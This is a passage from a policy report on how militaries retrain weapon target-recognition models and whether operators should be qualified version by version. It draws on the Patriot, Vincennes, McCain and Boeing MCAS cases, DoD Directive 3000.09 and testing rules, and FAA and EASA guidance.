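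The Ministry of Defence reported that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This was nearly the opposite of what the tests had shown. Crews practiced recognizing generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. Hawley adds that the Army relied on rote drills, tested crews on those drills and often put inexperienced people in key positions. He quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

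Hawley writes that users either did not hear about the classification problems or heard about them and did little. The second possibility matters because a military could describe a new version's errors well and still see no change in how crews behave. His account draws on classified inquiry reports that outsiders can't check, and on interviews and documents collected after the event. It explains what led to the Army's shootings, but it can't show how many crews would have held their fire if they had known more.

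The general who commissioned the Army Research Laboratory's review had asked about a "lack of vigilance" among operators. Hawley's team traced the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. They recommended giving operators real control over firing decisions and building more expert crews. The Defense Science Board wanted training to include confusing scenarios with surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Crews who train this way have to judge the software's answers for themselves, as NG pilots moving to the MAX now do when they practice with a false sensor reading.

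### Ding's argument about software development

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, explains such accidents by the way militaries buy software. He contrasts this explanation with two older ones. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one event quickly sets off the next. High reliability theory holds that some organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they learn from failures and defer to experienced staff. Ding objects that people usually apply both theories only after a system enters service.

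Much military software follows a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements first and then design, build, test and deliver in sequence. Operators try the product near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because developers produce confusing displays, miss hazards that users would have spotted, and learn of other hazards when changes have become too expensive.

He tests the argument by process tracing, which means following the chain of causes within each case and comparing it with what each theory predicts. He chose accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the two older theories, which makes the test harder for his own. His sources include declassified documents, an archive of expert discussions about computer failures, and interviews with people who built or tested the systems. Besides the Patriot shootings, he studies three cases:

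- In July 1988, the U.S. warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper.
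- In August 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its new bridge system had touch screens in place of mechanical throttles, and in backup mode it let several stations take over the steering. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernized the system.
- In August 2021, the U.S. Air Force used planning software from its in-house developer, Kessel Run, to schedule the evacuation flights from Kabul. When the volume of flights overloaded the software, the developers made several fixes within 12 hours, using feedback from the people operating it. Ding credits their practice of releasing small changes and testing them with users.

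The cases are good evidence that design decisions limit what a crew can do later, but weaker evidence that the waterfall process causes more accidents than the alternative. Three of the four cases are accidents, and Ding does not compare accident rates between systems built in the two ways. Kessel Run's success comes from one 17-day operation with a scheduling tool, and he acknowledges both limits. The engineer's account of Aegis relies on memory from decades earlier, and his managers had reasons to refuse, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading operators.

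Ding also uses Dhahran as an illustration, but his reading goes beyond GAO's. He writes that the Army did not give the corrected software priority because specialists doubted that anyone would run a battery for so long. In GAO's account, officials released the correction five days after they received the Israeli data, and transport caused the delay. The mistaken assumption about users caused harm through the warning, which a better development process would not necessarily have improved.

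Ding's remedy, frequent releases with feedback from users, would have helped to fix Patriot's known errors sooner. But crews of retrained weapons would have to learn each new version, and they could do worse for a while after an incompatible update, as the Mechanical Turk workers did. Ding doesn't examine this difficulty.

### Comparing the accidents with MCAS

Boeing's staff knew about MCAS and kept it out of the manuals. Crews in the weapon accidents lacked information for several different reasons:

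| Case | Before the accident | What crews received |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS, first crash | Known to the developer but not passed on | Nothing |
| MCAS, second crash | Passed on without practice | A bulletin with the symptoms and the procedure |
| Dhahran, until February 11 | Apparently unknown to the developer | Nothing |
| Dhahran, from February 21 | Passed on in unusable form | A warning with no time limit |
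| Tornado | Misclassification known from tests but not passed on | Training to trust the system |
| F/A-18 | Misclassification known in general, but perhaps not this cause | Training to trust the system |
| *Vincennes* | Correct data in a form that was hard to use | Separate altitude readings |
| *McCain* | Passed on in unusable form | Poor technical documentation |

The F/A-18 case is hard to classify because nobody has publicly established why the computer mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Ding attributes the error to pulses from several Patriot radars operating close together, which could produce false missile tracks when the radars followed the same aircraft. One of his sources is an analysis described in its title as an "informed guess". If he is right, crews could have learned that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and still not have expected this failure.

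The *Vincennes* crew may also have encountered a hidden software behavior. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a different track number and reused the old one for a landing U.S. Navy aircraft. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received data on the descending Navy aircraft. Alternatively, they may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

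Boeing's employees wanted to avoid extra training for pilots, but nothing in the Patriot record points to a similar motive for leaving crews uninformed. Hawley describes a culture of trust in the technology and little urgency about its faults. Both organizations also relied on a mistaken belief about users, Boeing about how quickly pilots would react and the Patriot office about how long crews would run their systems.

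With a retrained model, the first Dhahran entry would probably be the most common. The Army found Patriot's clock error only because Israeli crews had recorded their systems in use. To warn operators about a new version's mistakes, a military would need similar recordings from the field and someone to check them quickly.

### How air forces introduce new software to pilots

Military pilots already fly aircraft whose software changes during their careers, so their training is the closest existing practice to what operators of retrained weapons would need. Heinitz, a retired lieutenant colonel who leads a mission analysis division for the Department of the Air Force, writes in *An Argument for Agile Autonomy in Airpower* (2025) that U.S. Air Force pilots are "fully briefed on software updates before they fly with them". He says safety procedures ensure adequate training on new systems.

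His statement is still weak evidence. He makes it in passing in an opinion article in a service journal and cites no regulation. He does not explain what a briefing contains, who decides when pilots also need simulator time, or whether anyone checks what pilots remember. In the FAA's terms, a briefing alone would count as Level A or B training, which is what MAX pilots had before the second crash.

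Heinitz mainly worries that this system can't keep up. Fighter pilots spend hundreds or thousands of hours learning how their jet behaves, and they rely on that knowledge in combat. If engineers could change the jet every day, or if every jet in a squadron had different equipment, that knowledge would become unreliable. He proposes that software should handle more of the flying and give pilots a few tactical options to choose from. In the fictional scenario that opens his article, a pilot wins a fight using missiles she barely recognizes, because software updated two days earlier tells her when to launch them.

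Heinitz's proposal would reduce what pilots have to know about each piece of equipment, but they would still need to know when the software's options are bad. The Patriot crews had about a minute to make that judgment in 2003. Heinitz supports his proposal with hypothetical scenarios and the example of Amazon's warehouse robots, not with trials of pilots, and a warehouse robot that picks the wrong item does little harm. The Defense Science Board drew a different lesson from the Patriot shootings and recommended more operator control over the system's major actions.

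## What US rules require when weapon software is retrained

The written US rules on updating weapon software come mainly from the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for weapons with autonomous functions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing (testing under realistic conditions) of systems that use AI.

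Under these rules, a change to a model can lead to a new approval, a legal review or new tests. Neither document ties new operator training to a new software version.

| Check | What triggers it when a model changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by senior officials | A substantial difference from the approved weapon | The service or agency that owns the weapon |
| Legal review | A modification of the weapon | The same service or agency |
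| Testing | Any change after the first operational tests | The Pentagon's director of operational testing, and the program manager |
| Operator training | Nothing tied to a version | The service or agency, in periodic reviews |

### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before formally developing such a weapon, a service needs approval from the Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding it, the service needs approval from the head of policy and the vice chairman again, and from the head of acquisition.

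Many weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones against equipment such as missiles.
- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

The target-recognition system in the toy example is semi-autonomous because it marks vehicles and the operator decides whether to fire. Its developers could release any number of new versions without senior approval. A Patriot battery defending a base probably falls under the second exemption even in its automatic mode.

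The first exemption makes sense only if the operator's decision is a real check on the software. An incompatible update can weaken that check, but the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous because the definition depends on who selects the target, not on how well that person can judge the software's advice.

### When retraining calls for a new senior review

When a service modifies an autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved, the directive requires a new review if the system's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, putting the new version outside the scope of that approval. The directive does not define "substantially".

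Four of these five items concern the conditions in which the military expects to use the weapon. A retrained model could make different mistakes even if the mission, environment, targets and expected countermeasures stayed the same. Only the word "algorithms" could cover that case, and its meaning is uncertain. The manual, for its own purposes, defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. On that definition, developers who repeat the same training process with new images get a new model from an unchanged algorithm, so the clause would not apply. But the directive's section on testing refers to "autonomy algorithms" that engineers can reprogram on new input data, which suggests that the algorithm itself changes.

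Routine retraining probably doesn't qualify even on this second reading. The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon's AI rapidly. Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that tests have shown the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. It would be odd to demand this speed and then require two senior reviews for each correction. The Patriot's classification errors also showed why quick corrections matter for safety, although a correction can introduce new errors.

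Suppose that senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon for attacking armored vehicles in a desert. The clause would apply to different kinds of retraining roughly as follows, though a service could reasonably disagree:

| New training images | What might differ | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The same vehicles in the same desert | Algorithms, on one reading | Probably not |
| Vehicles in snow, before a deployment to the north | Operating environment | Probably |
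| Mobile radars, as an additional target | Targets | Probably |
| Decoys that the enemy has started to use | Expected countermeasures | Only if the approval did not allow for such decoys |

The clause compares a modified weapon with the version officials approved, not with the previous release. This keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed, as they could across the 737 variants. But it works only if someone tests the latest version against the approved one, which may be several years old by then.

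### Who decides what is substantial

The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies decide which weapons to submit for review. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only if these organizations ask. According to the directive's flow chart, a service that considers its weapon not substantially different from the approved one can proceed under ordinary acquisition rules.

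The directive also requires services to document their reasons for treating a weapon as exempt from review, for example because they consider it semi-autonomous. That requirement does not mention the other way to avoid a review, which is to find that a modified weapon is close enough to the approved one. A service could therefore make that finding, the most important judgment about a retrained model, and leave little record of it.

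Boeing had a similar role with the MAX's list of differences. A military service also has a reason to play down changes, because it wants its weapons in the field quickly. Unlike Boeing, it may lose its own people if it misjudges a change. As a further safeguard, the directive makes regional commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without approval.

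The services may have no precedent to follow. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, and when the department reissued the directive in 2023, it was still unclear whether any had. Perhaps no proposed weapon met the criteria, or those that did received waivers, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

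Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the new text for leaving key terms ambiguous and keeping the waivers. Ambiguity can also make officials too cautious. According to Lawfare, some department leaders had read the earlier version of the directive as a barrier to developing any autonomous weapons. A service could therefore use the word "substantially" to justify sending every update for review or none.

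### Testing a model after an update

The testing rules apply much more widely than the senior review because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of any further change to make sure that critical safety features have not become worse. Testers must use the best methods available to the department and look for new operating states, meaning the system's status at a given moment, such as searching or tracking. The director of operational testing can require extra tests for each new or revised state.

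This approach suits software with distinct modes, such as a bridge system with a backup mode. Version 5 of the toy model searches for vehicles, scores them and marks them exactly as version 4 did, so it has no new operating state. The directive doesn't specify whether the ability to recognize a parked coach counts as a critical safety feature, so it is unclear whether version 5 has lost one.

The manual gives more detail on learned models, concentrating on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue after fielding. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models. They must also identify the regression tests, which check that what worked before still works, and record how the data and models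 have changed from version to version. The organizations that run operational tests withhold some test data from developers so that they can't tune a new version to pass.

Testers must also consider that training on the same data can produce a different model each time. A developer who lost version 5 and trained it again might get a model with different errors, and would have to treat it as a new version.

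The program manager, who is in charge of developing and sustaining the weapon, writes the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. It helps that these criteria are set in a plan before anyone is pressing for a particular release. But the manager is also responsible for delivering the weapon, and the manual sets no minimum, such as a number of new errors that would always require a retest. For major programs on an oversight list, the director of operational testing reviews and approves the test plans, which gives some protection against lax criteria.

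The choice of measurements matters as well. The manual requires metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it marks. These are the results for the four vehicles in the toy example:

| | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Recall | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

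Version 5 scores better on all three metrics, but it marks the parked coach, which version 4 did not. Update compatibility would reveal a new error of this kind, but none of the three metrics does. The manual lists differential testing, which could help. Testers run similar programs on the same inputs and treat disagreements as signs of a fault. The two versions disagree on three of the four vehicles, and two of those disagreements are improvements. Someone who knows the right answers would still have to separate the new errors from the corrections.

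The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test systems during development, warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Models can be sensitive to small changes in their input, and some are too complex to inspect. It adds that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from particular tests, so a good result for version 4 is limited evidence about version 5. The guidebook treats AI that follows rules written by people as ordinary software that needs no special methods. By that standard, MCAS and the Patriot's 1991 clock were ordinary software, and a retrained model is harder to test than either.

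### Operators as part of the tested system

The manual requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the range in which it normally performs well. Testers must also assess whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm, and whether the instructions given to users are good enough. Boeing would have learned a lot from such a test with a failed angle-of-attack sensor. The guidebook similarly calls for testers to examine, during development, human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's actual reliability.

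These requirements come close to measuring an operator's mental model, but the results depend on which operators take part. The FAA chooses its T2 pilots for their experience on the old aircraft, but the manual has no equivalent rule about which version test operators should already know.

It's also unclear whether a routine update would lead to any test with operators. The manual directs test organizations to automate as much as possible, including their regression tests. Automation is probably the only way to test a model that changes every month. But rerunning 10,000 images through version 5 overnight measures only the model's performance, not how operators who are used to version 4 will respond to the new version.

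The rules tie operator training to software updates less closely than they tie testing. The services must certify that operators have been trained on a weapon's capabilities, and must periodically review that training, but the directive does not define "periodically" or mention software versions. Senior officials also check that operators and commanders have adequate training before an autonomous weapon is fielded, but this check does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons. A service could retrain the toy model, pass the tests and send version 5 to its units without telling the operators about the coaches, and it would not break any rule in the directive or the manual.

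Program staff must include model cards in a test strategy. These short documents describe a model's capabilities, limitations and measured performance. Instructors could use them, but a card for version 5 that reported only the three metrics above would show an operator only that the model had improved. To be useful to her, it would also have to list the cases in which version 5 is worse.

### The 2026 review of the directive

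In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, warning that a rapid revision could put U.S. and allied troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

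Much of the public debate has been about definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, argues for updating the existing categories instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The definitions determine which weapons need senior approval, so such a change could bring some target-selection software under the modification clause for the first time. It would not settle what "substantially" means when that software is retrained.

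The presidential memorandum requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a contractor from quietly replacing version 4 with version 5, if the change counts as material. But the government can know about a change when operators don't, as the split between FAA offices over MCAS showed.

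### Reviews under pressure to move faster

The same memorandum calls for the most advanced AI models to reach national security staff "without delay". It doesn't set a number of days, and it mainly covers access to commercial models, not the retraining of a weapon's target recognition. On September 28, Hegseth signed a more specific memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he reissued it in November.

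ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes how the memo changes the burden of proof. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and officials must accept another service's earlier approvals and test results for the same configuration or use. When tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, approvers are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. The FAA's rule for differences training at airlines does the reverse, making the full course the default.

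The memo also bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The ban applies to the same "system, configuration and use case", according to the department's announcement, as carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If new parameters count as a new configuration, a service can still review a retrained model. If "configuration" means only the equipment and how a unit has set it up, version 4's review also covers version 5 unless someone can show a new risk. Finding a new risk in a learned model may require the tests that a review would have prompted.

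Faster reviews could help operators in some cases. Drones can kill soldiers while a review is pending, and the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late. The memo's preference for existing test data is also reasonable when the software hasn't changed, but it is a problem when officials rely on data from an earlier version of a model.

It is harder to establish how often weapon developers retrain their models, because the military rarely publishes the test plans that must include this information. The memo's deadlines give a rough idea of how much retraining a review process could handle. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days, and if an approving official hasn't replied after 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. With monthly retraining, a 10-day review would take up a third of each version's time in service.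 With weekly retraining, the next version would arrive before the review was finished, so the services would have to review the retraining process as a whole or treat most new versions as covered by an earlier review.

The pressure for speed extends beyond counter-drone weapons. Two days after the counter-drone memo, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office in charge will try out a purchasing process that connects operators directly with developers and emphasizes rapid testing and fielding. This process resembles the one Ding recommends and has the same drawback for crews of retrained weapons.

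MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the department has tightened its rules for code written with AI. Since September 8, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety, and development teams must record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software. A reviewer can read such code line by line, but nobody can read a retrained model's parameters that way, so the model has to be checked by testing it and monitoring the weapon in use.

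Monitoring, which the directive relies on to show when a change in the design or the operating environment calls for more tests, may be the weakest part of the system. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools for tasks such as processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in the field, and the office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts as of February. If nobody monitors a model's performance after release,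 the military will probably learn about its new errors from the crews who run into them.

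## Whether weapon operators could be qualified version by version

US rules link weapon testing, but not operator training, to software updates, and no military or regulator appears to have published a proposal for licensing weapon operators by software version. The closest published idea is from Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), whose *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* proposes a tool to help US commanders judge whether the data that guides an uncrewed aircraft is ready for combat. They note that the Army still assesses the readiness of Patriot units only by maintenance and equipment replacement, even though crews' excessive trust in the software contributed to the 2003 shootings. All seven of the tool's criteria concern the data, such as its security and accessibility, so a unit could score well even if its operators had never seen the latest software version.

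### How civil regulators plan to treat learned software

Civil regulators have begun to decide how to treat retrained AI software. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers of learned AI may collect data in service and release an updated version, but each new version must go through safety assurance, which means showing that its risks are acceptable. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often developers can update, and it wants methods scaled to the size of the revision. It considers qualifying each version of learning AI impossible, so regulators would have to assess the learning process itself.

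The FAA also explains why its usual methods don't fit neural networks. Engineers normally break an aircraft's requirements down into detailed ones and trace each part of the design back to them, but a neural network may have thousands of weights that they can't trace to any requirement. They may also be unable to list the ways it can fail, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behavior in advance. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing instead, and plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses first.

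The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a firmer limit in its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, saying it would at first accept models trained on labeled examples only at software level C or below. Civil aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in extreme maneuvers "hazardous", which corresponds to level B, so EASA would probably not yet accept a learned version of MCAS. A model that marks targets for a crew to shoot would presumably belong in level A or B as well.

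EASA is now turning this guidance into rules, though none of them apply to weapons. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the 2024 guidance. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace (2025). In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations that a person supervises remotely or not at all. The comment period closed on August 12.

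Both agencies focus on approving the software, but they also consider its users. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warned that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates and that people may trust them too much or too little. It advised regulators to ask how applicants will train users and whether people could realistically do what applicants expect of them when something goes wrong. Neither agency seems to have proposed that pilots qualify separately on each version.

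### A scheme adapted from the civil one

The scheme below is original to this report, and no military has tested it. It adapts the FAA's procedure for new aircraft variants to retrained target-recognition models.

The military would first choose a baseline version, on which every operator would complete a full course and pass a check. It would then compare each new release with both the baseline and the previous release, so that many small changes couldn't add up unnoticed. Some operators would also arrive from versions in between, after leave or a transfer. Twelve versions make 66 pairs, and an operator could move in either direction within each pair. The military couldn't run trials with operators for every move, so it would have to concentrate on the baseline and the version that most units are using.

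An independent board takes the role of the FAA's Flight Standardization Board. It needs engineers who can run the model, instructors, and experienced operators, and it should not report to the program manager who has to deliver the weapon. If testers and trainers sit on the same board, word of a change is more likely to pass from one group to the other, which did not happen when MCAS was redesigned.

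The board's engineers then run the old and new versions on images the developers have never seen. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, they would find 140 disagreements, including 50 new errors, and look for anything those 50 have in common. If most involve coaches and long trailers, the board can describe the change in a sentence. If they have no obvious pattern, the board can still keep the images as training material.

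The board next runs a trial with operators who are in practice on the old version. It tells them nothing about the new one, as the FAA does with its T2 pilots. The operators work through realistic scenarios with the old version and then with the new one. The board sets a standard in advance, for example that operators must reject a wrong mark on a civilian vehicle, and also checks whether they do worse with the new version than with the old.

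Testers already have some of the tools for such trials. The *2023 Annual Report* of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes digital tools that fed realistic target scenes into live Patriot batteries. The system and its operators faced a simulated full-scale conflict, including simultaneous missile, cyber and electronic attacks. The board could add cases that the new version is known to get wrong.

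Operators who take part in the trials also need some protection. The FAA states in its 2025 guidance that failing a check during an evaluation does not affect a pilot's certificate. Without a similar rule, operators might avoid the trials, or unit commanders might send only their best people.

The board uses the results to set a training grade, borrowing the FAA's letters:

| Result | Grade | What operators do before using the new version |
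|---|---|---|
| Unbriefed operators meet the standard, and forgetting the change would do no harm | A | Read a notice |
| Unbriefed operators meet the standard, but they need to know about some new errors | B | Attend a briefing with example images and take a short test |
| Operators meet the standard only after practicing on selected images | C | Practice on those images and pass a check on different ones |
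| Operators meet the standard only after practicing as a crew | D | Practice and pass a check in realistic scenarios |
| Operators still fail | E | Take a full course, as for a new system |

Version 5 of the toy model, which marks parked coaches as armored, would probably get a B if unbriefed operators recognized the coaches on their screens anyway. If many accepted the marks, it would get at least a C. It could not get an A, because an operator who forgot about the coaches might fire on one.

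Finally, a lock stops operators from using versions on which they have not qualified. The FAA enforced its training requirement for the corrected MAX software through the airlines' training records. A weapon could enforce its own requirement by checking the operator's record when she logs in. If she had not qualified on the installed version, the weapon would still work but would not show her the model's marks, so she would have to identify the vehicles herself.

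This would suit a system that helps a gunner look for vehicles, but not a Patriot battery facing ballistic missiles, where a crew can't do the computer's work by hand. Records can be out of date, and the only qualified operator may be wounded. Commanders would need a way to override the lock, and the system should record each override so that the board can see how often units rely on unqualified operators.

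### What the scheme would cost

The training hours are easy to calculate. An hour might cover a briefing and some practice on images, and eight hours might cover a day of crew scenarios. These are the hours each operator would spend in a year if every release needed the same training:

| Releases per year | At 1 hour each | At 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| 4 | 4 hours | 32 hours |
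| 1 | 1 hour | 8 hours |

Twelve hours a year is a modest burden. Ninety-six hours a year is twelve working days, which a full-time soldier might manage. But a reservist who trains one weekend a month and two weeks a year would spend almost a third of that time on updates to a single system. At 96 hours each, 2,000 operators would need 192,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 96 full-time staff. The grades can reduce this a lot. If ten of the twelve releases needed only a notice and the other two needed a full day each, an operator would spend about 16 hours a year.

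The operator trials are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the board wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of operators would fail with the new version. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, the chance of 59 operators in a row succeeding would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8 percent. The board therefore needs at least 59 trials without a failure. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, it needs 299.

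Such a strict test would also reject many good versions. If only 1 percent of operators would really fail, there is still a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 59 trials. The board could allow one failure, but it would then need more operators:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

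With 93 trials and one failure allowed, a version with a true failure rate of 1 percent would be rejected about 24 percent of the time.

The board can't count ten trials from each of six operators as 60 independent trials, because an operator who misunderstands the new version might fail all ten. For a system with a crew of three, 59 independent trials would require 177 people. Monthly releases would require 708 trials a year under the 5 percent standard and 3,588 under the 1 percent standard. The FAA used eight pilots to evaluate the 737-10, a variant that took years to certify.

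A military is unlikely to run 59 operator trials a month for one weapon. It could run all 59 for the baseline and for releases where the model comparison finds many new errors, and use smaller trials for the rest. The grades of most versions would then depend mainly on the model comparison, and therefore on the test images.

### Changes that nobody has listed

The most serious objection to the scheme is that the civil levels grade only differences that someone can list. For the MAX, an engineer could have written "MCAS moves the stabilizer without pilot input" in the table of differences, and the board could have graded it. After retraining, the only entry developers can write with confidence may be that the parameters have changed, and nobody can grade that.

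One reply is that a board can measure behavior directly. The FAA already does this in T2, where evaluators don't need to understand a new wing's aerodynamics to see whether pilots can fly the aircraft. A military board could likewise grade version 5 by how well unbriefed operators use it, even if nobody could explain what had changed. This works for grading, at least when the trials include enough operators.

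Measured behavior can also provide much of the training material. The experiment with the ball-collecting software agent suggests that operators could learn from the images on which the two versions behave differently, even if no instructor can describe the change.

The reply is weakest when the board chooses what to test. If version 5 confuses one kind of civilian truck with a missile launcher, and that truck appears in one image out of 1,000, a random test set of 1,000 images has a 37 percent chance of containing none. With 3,000 images the chance falls to 5 percent, but the set would contain only about three examples, which engineers could easily mistake for scattered errors. They might need 10,000 correctly labeled images to get about ten examples and notice the pattern.

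Test images may also differ from what crews see in the field. Novak (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes an experiment in which Google researchers trained 50 versions of an image recognition model with the same process. All of them did well on the usual test, but their results varied widely on stress tests with unusual images. Some versions that handled pixelated images well, for example, did badly on high-contrast ones.

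A board that tested only ordinary images might therefore have found two versions equivalent even though they would behave very differently in fog or at dusk. The board can add stress tests, but only for conditions that someone has thought of. An enemy can also look for untested conditions, which aircraft designers rarely have to consider.

A military could find more of the unlisted changes by running the new version in the background on units' equipment while crews keep using the old one. The equipment would record the images on which the two versions disagree, and analysts would check only those, which in the earlier example means 140 images instead of 1,000. The images would come from the places where crews work, so they would probably include more of the objects that matter. But the equipment would need spare computing power and a way to send images back, and someone would still have to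 establish what the disputed objects were.

Measuring behavior can therefore replace the list for changes common enough to show up in tests. For rare changes, the scheme would give operators little more protection than the FAA's tests gave pilots against MCAS, which acted wrongly only after a sensor failed. Qualifying operators for each version would be a poor main safeguard for a weapon whose operators have no time to check a mark, because a rare new error could kill someone before anyone found it.

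### Pressure to call an update minor

Developers will usually prefer a low grade, because each grade above A delays the release and requires more training time. Unit commanders may agree, since they lose operators to the course. Boeing had a similar incentive to keep MAX training at Level B, and one airline's contract would have penalized it financially if more training was required. A weapons contract that penalized a developer for every hour of operator training would create the same problem, although it might also encourage the developer to make its updates more compatible.

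The board can limit this by running the model comparison on every release, including updates described as minor. It can also publish a numerical threshold in advance, for example requiring an operator trial whenever a release makes new errors on more than 2 percent of the test images. But developers may then tune their models to stay just under the limit, especially if the board reuses images and their contents become known, so the board would have to replace the images regularly. A developer could also split a large change into several small releases, which is another reason to compare each one with the baseline.

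Secrecy makes it harder to qualify operators for each version. A list of a model's mistakes would help an enemy as much as an operator, and it is more likely to leak as a military briefs more operators. If an opposing army learned that a system marked parked coaches as armor, it could use coaches as decoys. Hayhurst and colleagues report that Chinese military strategists plan to "hide the real and inject the false" in electronic warfare, which means feeding misleading signals to U.S. systems.

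A military can classify the list of errors and brief operators only on those that matter where they are going. But it can't easily publish draft findings for comment, as the FAA does for pilots and airlines, so outsiders would have no chance to notice a missing item. The scheme would therefore depend more on the board's independence than the civil system does.

Wartime urgency is a more reasonable objection than a developer's wish to save money. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, electronic warfare threats used to change slowly enough that the U.S. military could take months to reprogram its systems, but Chinese equipment now improves too fast for that process. They want electronic warfare specialists deployed near the front to update uncrewed aircraft directly, without relying on vulnerable data links. A board at home might never see some of the resulting versions.

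Delay has a cost, but how large it is depends on how well operators know the old version. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 images to include training. It compares an operator who accepts every recommendation with one who can spot half of the errors of a version she knows:

| Choice | Errors if she accepts everything | Errors if she can spot half |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 100 | 50 |
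| Use the new version at once | 60 | 55 |
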